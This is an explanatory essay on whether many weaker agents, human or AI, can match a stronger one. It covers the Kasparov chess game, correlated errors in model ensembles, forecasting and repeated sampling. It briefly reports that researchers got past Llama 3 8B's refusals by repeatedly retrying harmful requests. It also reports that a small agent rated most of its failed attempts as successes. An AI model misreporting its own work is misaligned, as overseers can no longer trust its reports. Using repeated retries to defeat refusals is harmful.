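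How well groups do also depends on the baseline. When people were asked to think of ways to sort foods into categories, groups came up with 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people who each matched that individual, with no overlap in their ideas, would have three times as many. Earlier research had found that people who work separately and pool their lists produce more ideas than people who work together. On a task where answers can be combined, separate workers should therefore get credit for all their answers, not just the best list.

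Such a comparison also gives individuals an advantage they would not have in ordinary work, because the researchers identified the best one after seeing the results. A manager who has to choose in advance may get someone closer to average, and the groups almost always beat such a person.

### Kasparov against the World

None of these experiments included a true expert, but a 1999 chess game did. Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played White against anyone who wanted to vote on Black's moves over the internet. Microsoft hosted the game, and each side had about a day per move. *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* (Green, 2024) puts the total number of voters at more than 50,000, and *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) gives an estimate of about 5,000 voters for a typical move. The move with the most votes was played, even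 without a majority.

Microsoft appointed four strong young players, aged 14 to 19, as coaches: Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz. Each recommended a move independently and explained it. Between 90% and 95% of voters saw only these recommendations. The rest used a discussion board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts.

Krush, who was 15, connected the board to the voters. She posted her analysis on the board, answered other people's ideas and exchanged emails with grandmasters, who hold chess's highest title. She and her helpers collected the results in a shared record of possible moves and replies, so people did not have to analyse the same bad moves again and voters could see the reasons for a recommendation.

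Her most famous contribution was a new queen move on the tenth move. In Krush and Regan (1999), *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, she recalls finding it while looking at positions on an old pocket chess set. She studied it for more than a week, checked it with her trainers and told Pähtz that she would propose it. It narrowly won the vote, and Kasparov called it an important contribution to chess. The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the 15th move, and a contributor known as "Yasha" first suggested the 26th. The plan behind the 18th came from Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won the international chess federation's world championship during the game. From the 10th move to the 50th, the voters followed Krush's recommendation every time.

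On the 51st move, the voters stopped following Krush's advice. She and the board's analysts had worked out a king move that they believed would secure a draw, but a pawn move with almost no published analysis narrowly won the vote. Someone claimed to have cast many false votes for the pawn move, which Microsoft said was impossible. Two moves later a participant, Martin Sims, cast about 5% of the votes by himself for a move that gave away the queen, to prove it could be done.

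On the 52nd move, voters narrowly chose a weaker move, and no cheating was proven. The board's analysts favoured Krush's choice, but two other coaches and the moderator preferred the weaker move, and the fourth coach was unavailable. On the 58th move, email problems kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and voters picked a move that the analysts already knew would lose quickly. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

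Bad votes had made the position harder to defend, but the move that lost the game in theory was the 54th, which was recommended by Krush, the coach whom voters had followed for most of the game. Marko and Haworth reported that later analysis pointed to a draw with a different move. Kasparov also missed the winning route in his own analysis straight after the game.

### How much the numbers contributed

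The game pitted many weaker players against a stronger one, so it bears directly on whether numbers can replace skill. However, the two sides had unequal resources. The World Team spent far more hours on the game than Kasparov could, but he also had advisers and a computer and could read much of his opponents' discussion.

Most of the 50,000 voters probably added little. They usually chose among four recommendations, and their own ideas were often poor. On one turn, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Bad votes did little harm as long as they were spread over many moves, and the vote worked well while most people trusted the same adviser. When they stopped, they chose moves that the best-informed members knew to be worse. The analysts had strong arguments, but these ran through dozens of variations that most voters never read. In the terms of Amir and colleagues, the right answer existed,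 but the majority could not recognize it.

Having many people helped more with analysis. Volunteers explored long lines of play, wrote software to browse them, archived the results and obtained computer calculations of rare endgames. Krush could not have done all of this alone, and several of the best ideas were not hers. Still, the useful contributors numbered closer to dozens than thousands, and they included several grandmasters. All were weaker than Kasparov, but almost none were mediocre. Marko, a volunteer editor for the team, had reason to think well of its work.

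The slow pace also helped the weaker side. With a day to think, players can look up openings and move pieces around on a board, so a champion's ability to calculate quickly matters less. Kasparov never played Krush alone, or the four coaches without the public, under the same rules, so we can only guess how much of the World Team's strength came from its size.

Two later games used much larger crowds. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, beat the public in a game on Chess.com, with voting from 30 September 2024 and advisers again assigned to the public. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, drew with more than 143,000 people on the same site, with a day for each move. They played freestyle chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, so memorized openings are of little use.

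That result is better than the World Team's in 1999, but it is harder to interpret. Chess programs gave modest help in 1999 and, as Green points out, had become far more powerful by 2024. There were too many voters to know how many of them consulted a program, so the result may reflect the strength of programs that play better than any human, rather than the combined skill of weaker players.

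## Averaging and voting when errors are shared

In Kasparov's game against the World, bad votes did little harm while they were spread across many moves, but much more once they were concentrated on one. Similarly, errors in many guesses do little harm to the average when they differ, but much more when the guesses share the same error.

The best-known example of combining many guesses comes from a 1906 livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 legible tickets in *Vox Populi*, a 1907 article in Nature. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the true weight of 1,198 pounds. Only half of the individual guesses fell between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds. In a later letter, Galton gave the mean as 1,197 pounds.

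This compares a crowd with its typical member, not with an expert. The entrants also included butchers and farmers who judged cattle for a living, so the contest doesn't show what a crowd of amateurs could do.

### Scattered and shared errors

Each guess contains an error that everyone shares, *b*, and an error of its own that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the individual errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the average of *n* guesses has an expected squared error of

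$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging more guesses reduces the error from individual scatter but not the error everyone shares. Suppose an ox's thick coat leads people to overestimate its weight by 50 pounds on average, and individual guesses vary around that average with a standard deviation of 60 pounds. A single guess is then typically off by about 78 pounds, the average of 100 guesses by just over 50, and the average of a million by about 50.

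Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for eight numerical estimates, 30 times each. One question was how many units of blood people donate per day. Gemini's single answers were off by 17% on average, but the mean of its 30 answers was off by only 1%. Another gave the share prices of an unnamed online retailer (Amazon) for 2010 to 2023 and asked for the 2024 average, which was about $185. Claude's single answers were off by 22.55% on average, and so was the mean of its 30 answers. The two figures can match only if every answer erred in the same direction, and Claude's were too low, typically $145.

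Mixing models did not remove this error. All three usually guessed too low on Amazon, and a pool of ten answers from each model was still off by 15%, compared with 16% for GPT-5 alone. The pool was more accurate than every single-model average on three of the eight questions.

### The effective number of agents

Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. In the ox example, *r* is the share of the total variation in errors that comes from the shared part, if that part differs from one ox to the next. The average of *n* such errors has a variance of

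$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\,r\bigr].$$

Independent agents would give σ²/*n* without the bracket. The *effective number of agents* is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the group's:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}.$$

The formula comes from survey statistics, where 100 people from one village tell a pollster less than 100 people from all over the country.

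| Correlation *r* | 4 agents | 16 agents | 100 agents | Limit (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At *r* = 0.3, 16 agents count as about 2.9 independent agents, and no number of agents counts as more than about 3.3. If voters are each right 60% of the time and the correlation between them is 0.3, the majority is right only about 65% of the time even with an unlimited number of voters, compared with 98% for 101 independent voters.

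### A law for the effective size of a team

The correlation may itself change as a team grows, for example because agents who read one another's answers start to agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, model it as *r* = *cN*^(−*β*) for a team of *N* agents, which gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+c\,(N-1)\,N^{-\beta}}.$$

The law is named after Ringelmann's 1913 finding about human teams. In it, *c* sets how strongly the agents' answers are correlated, and *β* sets how fast the correlation fades as the team grows. If *β* is zero, the effective number can never exceed 1/*c*. If *β* is 0.25, it keeps rising, but doubling it takes a team sixteen times as large. If *β* is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team.

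To estimate both numbers, a developer runs teams of two, three and five agents on at least 200 questions and counts how many different answers each team gave to each question, weighting each answer by how often it came up. Five agents count as one if they all agree and as five if they all disagree. The developer then fits the curve to the average count for each team size and extends it to larger teams. This doesn't require an answer key.

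Bertalanič and Fortuna tested these predictions on teams of 7 to 30 copies. The average error was 5.5% for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B and between 6% and 12% for two other small models. The older formula with a constant *r* accounts for much of that accuracy, since its error for Qwen was 8.3%. The worked example is also inconsistent. It lists pilot efficiencies (effective agents divided by actual agents) of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65, but the curve derived from them gives 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31.

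The main experiment used up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on three tests. MMLU-Hard has difficult exam questions and GPQA has graduate-level science questions, both with four options, while GSM-Hard has arithmetic problems with a numerical answer. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate version it saw the other copies' answers, and in the self-correction version only its own. The team's answer was the most common one.

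| Test | One copy | 30 copies, debate | 30 copies, self-correction | Effective number (debate / self-correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 57.9% | 58.7% | 1.1 / 1.2 |
| GPQA | 30.3% | 31.8% | 31.3% | 1.2 / 1.3 |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 26.4% | 28.2% | 1.8 / 6.1 |

These results compare a team of copies with a single copy, but the team wrote 90 answers for every one the single copy wrote. On the multiple-choice tests, the team scored one to three percentage points higher. The gain on the arithmetic test was much larger, partly because wrong numbers scatter widely and split the vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the gain to the second look at the problem rather than the exchange of ideas, because copies that saw only their own answers did about as well. Debate also made unanimous mistakes more common. On GPQA, all 30 copies ended on the same wrong answer for 48% of the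 questions after debate, and for 35% after self-correction.

The effective numbers in the table measure how varied the answers are, so thirty independent agents who always answered correctly would also count as one. The correlation in whether the copies are right is a better guide for voting. Before any discussion, this was 0.96 on MMLU-Hard and 0.92 on GPQA, so 30 copies counted as fewer than 1.1 independent voters. Much of the correlation arises because the same questions are hard for every copy, and voting cannot help with those.

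Larger models gave even less varied answers. On the arithmetic test, the effective number for 30 debating copies fell from 1.8 to 1.2 when the models had 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Nearly all the models were small, no team had more than 30 agents, and none used tools, so the law has not been tested on the large agent systems that companies now build.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

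Using several models instead of one helps only if they fail on different questions or in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors, using several hundred models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

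Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to build a group of models with independent errors by collecting the best ones available.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without internet access, on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The vote scored lower because the other models outvoted Gemini when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong.

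At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is almost no evidence that the group has knowledge a good checker could use. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of them.

### Two diverse agents against sixteen identical ones

The case for mixing models looks stronger when they are about equally good. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built teams of 2 to 16 agents using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested the teams on seven sets of questions covering school mathematics, school science, formal logic, medicine, everyday reasoning and common misconceptions. In some teams, each agent had a different persona, such as a mathematician or a careful logician. Other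 teams mixed the models, and some did both. The table shows the results for majority votes.

| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Two diverse agents did slightly better than 16 identical ones with an eighth of the calls. When the agents debated for four rounds instead of voting, the result was much the same (67.9% against 65.5%). Personas added almost nothing to a team of copies but about five points to a team of different models.

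The identical teams' score is an average over the three models, though, so a mixed team could beat it without beating the best of the three. Yang and colleagues give results for each model on the formal logic questions. Two diverse agents scored 48.4% by voting there, against 44.4% for 16 copies of the best model, Qwen. The gap is five questions out of 126, and two copies of Qwen with different personas also beat the 16 identical copies. When every team used personas, the mixed team scored between 2 points lower and 4 points higher than the best single-model team of the same size. In debates, mixed teams of four or more led by 5 to 14 points.

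New prompts may sometimes help for a reason other than diversity. Without personas, GPT-5 mini scored between 0% and 6% on the same four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. With personas, it scored between 35% and 55%. A score far below chance suggests a fault in how the model gave its answers or how the researchers' software read them, and the new prompts may have fixed it.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested debating teams of 30 agents that mixed three families of small models. The effective number of agents rose from 1.1 to 1.3 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.8 to 2.3 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.3 on GPQA, but stayed below three on every benchmark.

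### Forecasting

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison between crowds and experts because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

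The expert benchmark comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a US intelligence forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. After each year, they picked out the most accurate 2% or so of their volunteers and called them superforecasters. Most were not specialists in the subjects they forecast, so their skill lay in judging probabilities.

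*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared superforecasters, members of the public and language models on 200 questions. The median forecast of 39 superforecasters scored 0.096, where lower is better. The median forecast of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best model scored about the same, at 0.122. The much larger public group did not match the superforecasters, although the superforecasters also had more time and could discuss the questions.

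In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) took the median of 12 language models' forecasts on each of 31 questions. This AI crowd scored 0.20 and a crowd of 925 human forecasters scored 0.19, too small a difference to be meaningful on so few questions. The models' forecasts averaged more than 50%, although only about half of the events happened, and taking the median cannot remove a bias that most of the models share.

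Single models have since improved. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. Its straight-line projection had models catching up in about November 2026. The comparison used individual models, so the gap would be closed by better models rather than by crowds of weaker ones.

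Forecasting also shows how people can add more to a crowd than copies can. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two people each have a separate piece of evidence that would raise it to 70%. Together the evidence supports about 84%, but the average of their forecasts is still 70%. For this reason the Good Judgment Project moved its crowd averages away from 50%. Two copies of a model that have read the same articles have the same evidence, so this adjustment would make their average overconfident.

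### How far copies can act as a crowd

Averaging or voting across copies of one model helps when their errors scatter, as in numerical estimates and problems with many possible wrong answers. Even then, a few copies provide most of the benefit. Yang and colleagues found that teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents, and Bertalanič and Fortuna recommend three to five copies for questions a model usually gets right and about ten for harder ones.

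When copies share an error, their agreement is misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. All four models were wrong on six of the questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each model's repeated runs mostly agreed. Someone who asked either model many times, or checked one against the other, would have thought those answers were reliable. The sample is small, and the paper presents the result as exploratory.

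Different prompts mainly help by changing how a model approaches a question, without adding to its knowledge. Different models help more because their training differs, but unless they are of similar quality, a vote does worse than the best one alone. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Bertalanič and Fortuna tested different tools. Tools should help in principle, because a search result or a calculation adds evidence that the copies do not already share. They would help least if every copy ran the same search and relied on the same mistaken page.

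## Thousands of attempts by weaker models, checked automatically

If only one copy in a hundred finds the right answer, a vote discards it, but software that can recognize the answer lets the group do as well as its best member. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this benefit by having language models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. Those models are now far behind the best, but a lot of later work on repeated attempts builds on the experiment.

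### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

All attempts at a problem used the same prompt and ran independently. The researchers measured coverage on five benchmarks and treated picking out a correct attempt as a separate question.

| Benchmark | Task | What decides whether an attempt is right |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | An answer key |
| MATH | Harder mathematics problems | An answer key |
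| MiniF2F-MATH | Proofs written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics | Lean's proof checker |
| CodeContests | Programming competition problems | Hidden test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite | Reported issues in real software | The software's own tests |

A new mathematics problem has no answer key, so coverage on GSM8K and MATH shows only the accuracy possible with a perfect checker.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
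|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

On SWE-bench Lite, the best system limited to one attempt, a combination of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43% of the issues. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was weaker than either model, so this result comes close to answering whether many attempts can make up for less skill, although DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had 250 attempts and the combined system had one. The pattern was the same on the other four benchmarks, where GPT-4o beat two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size), when each had one attempt. With enough attempts, both Llama models passed GPT-4o's single-attempt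 score. The experiment did not include human experts.

Gemma-2B's coverage rose more than 300-fold, but it still failed to solve 93% of the CodeContests problems. The Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, solved none of them. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models' training included too little code. In theory, a language model gives every possible text some small probability, so unlimited attempts would solve every problem. But a model that needs a million attempts at each problem is of little practical use.

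### What the attempts cost

Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, using the same agent software for every model.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues fixed | Cost for 300 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five attempts by the weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, fixed more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o for less than a third of the money. Each DeepSeek attempt fixed about two-thirds as many issues as a GPT-4o attempt at an eighteenth of the price. But reaching 56% took 250 attempts, which at these prices cost $1.80 per issue, more than ten times as much as a single attempt by Claude.

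In another test, the researchers let both Llama models retry and gave them the same number of arithmetic operations, so the model with 8 billion parameters could make roughly nine attempts for each one by the model with 70 billion. The smaller model had higher coverage at every budget on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests. The MiniF2F result is the most useful, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct without an answer key.

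### Picking out the right attempt

On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, meaning it found the right answer at least once on 126 of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose one answer without the answer key: taking the most common answer, taking the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and taking a vote weighted by those ratings. With the extra attempts, the largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem, even though the model had found right answers to about 20 more.

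Voting could not have found right answers that appear once in a thousand attempts, since they never become the most common answer. The scoring model might have found them, because most were not lucky guesses. The researchers read 105 GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and more than 90% used valid reasoning.

Automatic tests can also be wrong. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, running the tests twice on the same code could give different results. Retrying makes this worse, because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If a wrong fix passes 1% of the time, 250 wrong fixes have a 92% chance of producing at least one pass. Brown and colleagues removed the affected issues and got similar results. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems the team could check rejected at least one solution that the benchmark lists as correct.

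### Why the last problems take so many attempts

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that, as the number of attempts grows, a few nearly impossible problems make a benchmark's average failure rate fall much more slowly than the failure rate on each problem. For example, an invented benchmark of 310 problems could be divided into groups, each ten times harder than the previous one and half as large.

| Success rate per attempt | Problems | Unsolved after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
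|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 80 | 72 | 29 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 40 | 36 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 310 | 198 | 95 | 43 |

Once there are enough attempts for a given difficulty, they quickly solve nearly all the problems at that level, but by then the next harder group makes up much of what is left. Ten times as many attempts therefore cut the number of unsolved problems by only a little more than half. If every problem had a 10% success rate per attempt, 100 attempts would solve practically all of them.

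The speed of this decline depends on how success rates are distributed among the hardest problems. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems with success rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1) near zero, the unsolved share after *k* attempts falls in proportion to *k*^(−*b*). In the table, *b* is about 0.3. When researchers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests, none of the requests was nearly impossible, so the failure rate fell faster than any power law, and they succeeded on every request within their budget.

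### Forecasting success at many attempts

Running ten thousand attempts at every problem takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict the result from fewer. The usual method plots success against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this often fails. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the early part of the curve can look different from the later part.

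Suppose the unsolved share after *k* attempts is 0.9/*k* + 0.05/*k*^0.1. It falls from 95% after one attempt to 13% after ten, mostly because the first term shrinks. Extending a straight line through those two points on a log-log plot gives 0.03% unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The formula gives 2%, because the second term shrinks much more slowly than the first.

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how difficulty varies across the benchmark. They assume that the problems' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. They choose the parameters that best explain how many attempts succeeded on each problem. The predicted unsolved share after *k* attempts is then

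$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt at a problem fails after *j* failed attempts. With *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 2.7, first attempts succeed 10% of the time on average. A problem still unsolved after 100 attempts is probably one of the hard ones, and the next attempt has only about a 0.3% chance of solving it. For large *k*, the unsolved share falls in proportion to *k*^(−*α*), which is the same power law as Schaeffer and colleagues'.

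The method also gives more attempts to harder problems. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or, if several are tied, to the one with the fewest attempts. This helps distinguish between low success rates, where small differences matter most. A thousand attempts will almost certainly solve a problem whether its success rate is 25% or 75%, but they are much more likely to solve it at 0.1% than at 0.01%.

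The researchers tested their forecasts on recorded data from mathematics, programming and harmful requests, with 10,000 attempts per problem. They used budgets of 10 to 1,000 attempts and predicted results for 10 to 1,000 attempts per problem. Their forecasts were the closest to the actual results across the models and benchmarks. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%, and an earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues usually underestimated success at large numbers of attempts.

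The forecasts assume that a model has a fixed success rate above zero on every problem, so they cannot identify problems it will never solve. The recorded data cannot measure rates below one in 10,000. The method also does not apply to agents that learn from their failures or to searches in which each attempt builds on earlier ones.

### Smaller and older models since 2024

More recently, researchers have tested whether small or old models can match newer ones by retrying. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two models with 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion and uses about 40 billion at a time. The agents used a command line for tasks such as repairing software and configuring systems. The easier set, TBLite, had 100 tasks, and the harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1, had 89.

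| Agents and checker | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, Qwen3.5-9B chooses one | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 chooses one | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, perfect checker | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

With a perfect checker, 32 attempts by the small model beat one attempt by the large model on the easier tasks. When the small model had to choose among its own attempts, it fell far short. Even when GLM-5.2 chose among Qwen3.5-9B's attempts, the results were worse than those from a single GLM-5.2 attempt per task.

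Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work, did better. Its 32 attempts covered 84.0% of the easier tasks and 61.8% of the harder ones. With GLM-5.2 choosing among them, it would have scored about 76% on the easier tasks, slightly above GLM-5.2's single attempt, but only about 47% on the harder ones. (These two scores follow from the share of the possible gain that GLM-5.2 recovered as a checker.)

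The "mlflow-register" job shows the problem with letting a weak model check its own work. Qwen3.5-9B completed it once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. The checkers only read the logs of what each agent had typed and seen. A checker that ran its own tests might do better, and Suvarna and colleagues suggest trying one.

The comparison favours the small models in some ways. Thirty-two attempts by a model with 9 billion parameters take roughly seven times the compute of one equally long attempt by a model that uses 40 billion at a time. The main experiments also used agent software designed for small models. In a separate trial with software that suited it better, GLM-5.2 completed 84.2% of the easier tasks in one attempt, about the same share as Tmax-9B completed with 32 attempts.

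*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models on the 350 hardest problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming competition problems. Fourteen models released before September 2024 succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts, while the 52 newer models succeeded in 27.6%. Given ten attempts per problem, the older models solved 7.0%, well below the 19.6% predicted by a simulation that treated attempts as independent. They fell short because their successes were concentrated on a few problems, and they failed most of the others on every attempt.

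The older group included some very small models as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so one of their attempts may use far more compute than an older model's. The test also stopped at ten attempts, while Brown and colleagues had gone to thousands. It shows that a few retries don't make up for a generation of progress on hard problems, but it doesn't show whether a thousand would.

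Many of the gains from retrying come early. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) gave coding models up to 50 attempts at each problem. On a set of basic programming exercises, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 93% of its eventual gain after eight attempts, which ran in parallel and took only 1.73 times as long as one. On LiveCodeBench, running the public tests was enough to pick out most of the correct programs that the small model wrote. Larger models stayed ahead mainly because they solved problems that the small model never did, and a better checker would have helped little on those problems.

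*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested whether small coding models should repair their failed programs or start again. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better with fresh attempts. Seeing their own failed program lowered their pass rate by 6 to 7 percentage points after eight rounds, and also showing them the real test results made no detectable difference. At 7 billion parameters, asking the model to reflect on its mistakes gained 0.8 points, within the margin of error, and used 2.5 times as much output. About half of the gain from retrying came by the second attempt, and almost none came after the seventh. The paper compares ways to use the same model, so it does not test whether small models can match large ones.

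### When the stronger model also retries

Most of these comparisons let the weaker model retry but not the stronger one. If both can retry, the weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger one's attempts to have the same chance of solving a given problem:

$$\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}=\frac{\ln(1-p_{\text{strong}})}{\ln(1-p_{\text{weak}})}.$$

If the stronger model succeeds 50% of the time and the weaker one 5%, it takes about 13.5 weak attempts to match one strong attempt's chance of at least one success, and 135 to match ten. If the weaker model's rate is 0.01%, it takes about 6,900 to match one. The ratio differs from problem to problem, so no single number of weak agents equals a strong one across a whole benchmark. On one job in *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

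When GLM-5.2 also had 32 attempts, it covered 92.0% of the easier tasks, compared with 84.0% for Tmax-9B. The gap had shrunk from 17.7 percentage points to 8.0, which Suvarna and colleagues call a substantial narrowing. But both models were also running out of tasks to solve, and the weaker model fell further behind in the ratio of unsolved tasks. Tmax-9B had 1.65 times as many as GLM-5.2 after one attempt and twice as many after 32.

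Larger experiments have given conflicting results on whether this is typical. Brown and colleagues found that the coverage curves of models from the same family had nearly the same shape, with a weaker model's curve shifted towards more attempts. A smaller model would then need a roughly constant multiple of a larger one's attempts to match its coverage. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on short programming exercises. They found that each increase in attempts reduced failures by a larger factor for models trained with more compute. If that holds more widely, retrying helps strong models most.

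The strongest current models still gain a lot from repeated attempts. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of agents that build software with a visual interface, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt and 18 within three. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested models on reasoning about laboratory procedures and scored the best of ten answers. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model on single attempts, recovered 39.5% of the credit it had missed on them, while three versions of GPT-5.6 recovered about 20% to 22%.

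Some models gain more from retrying than their single-attempt scores suggest. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on planning experiments that copy pieces of DNA. Anthropic's Opus did better than OpenAI's Sol on single attempts, but after ten attempts Sol had solved 33 of the 50 tasks at least once and Opus only 29. Sol could solve more of the tasks, but it solved them less reliably. A less reliable agent can therefore be the better one to copy, provided that a scientist can recognize the good plan among the ten. The best model, OpenAI's Astra, solved 36 tasks and failed all ten attempts at the other 14.

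## A million-step puzzle solved by small models

Retrying a whole task is impractical when the task is long, because one mistake spoils the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. The alternative is to catch errors at each step, before the next step builds on them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin built on this idea. MAKER solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using one of OpenAI's smaller models.

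### The puzzle

Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, because the player has to move the smaller disks off the largest one and later back on top of it. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

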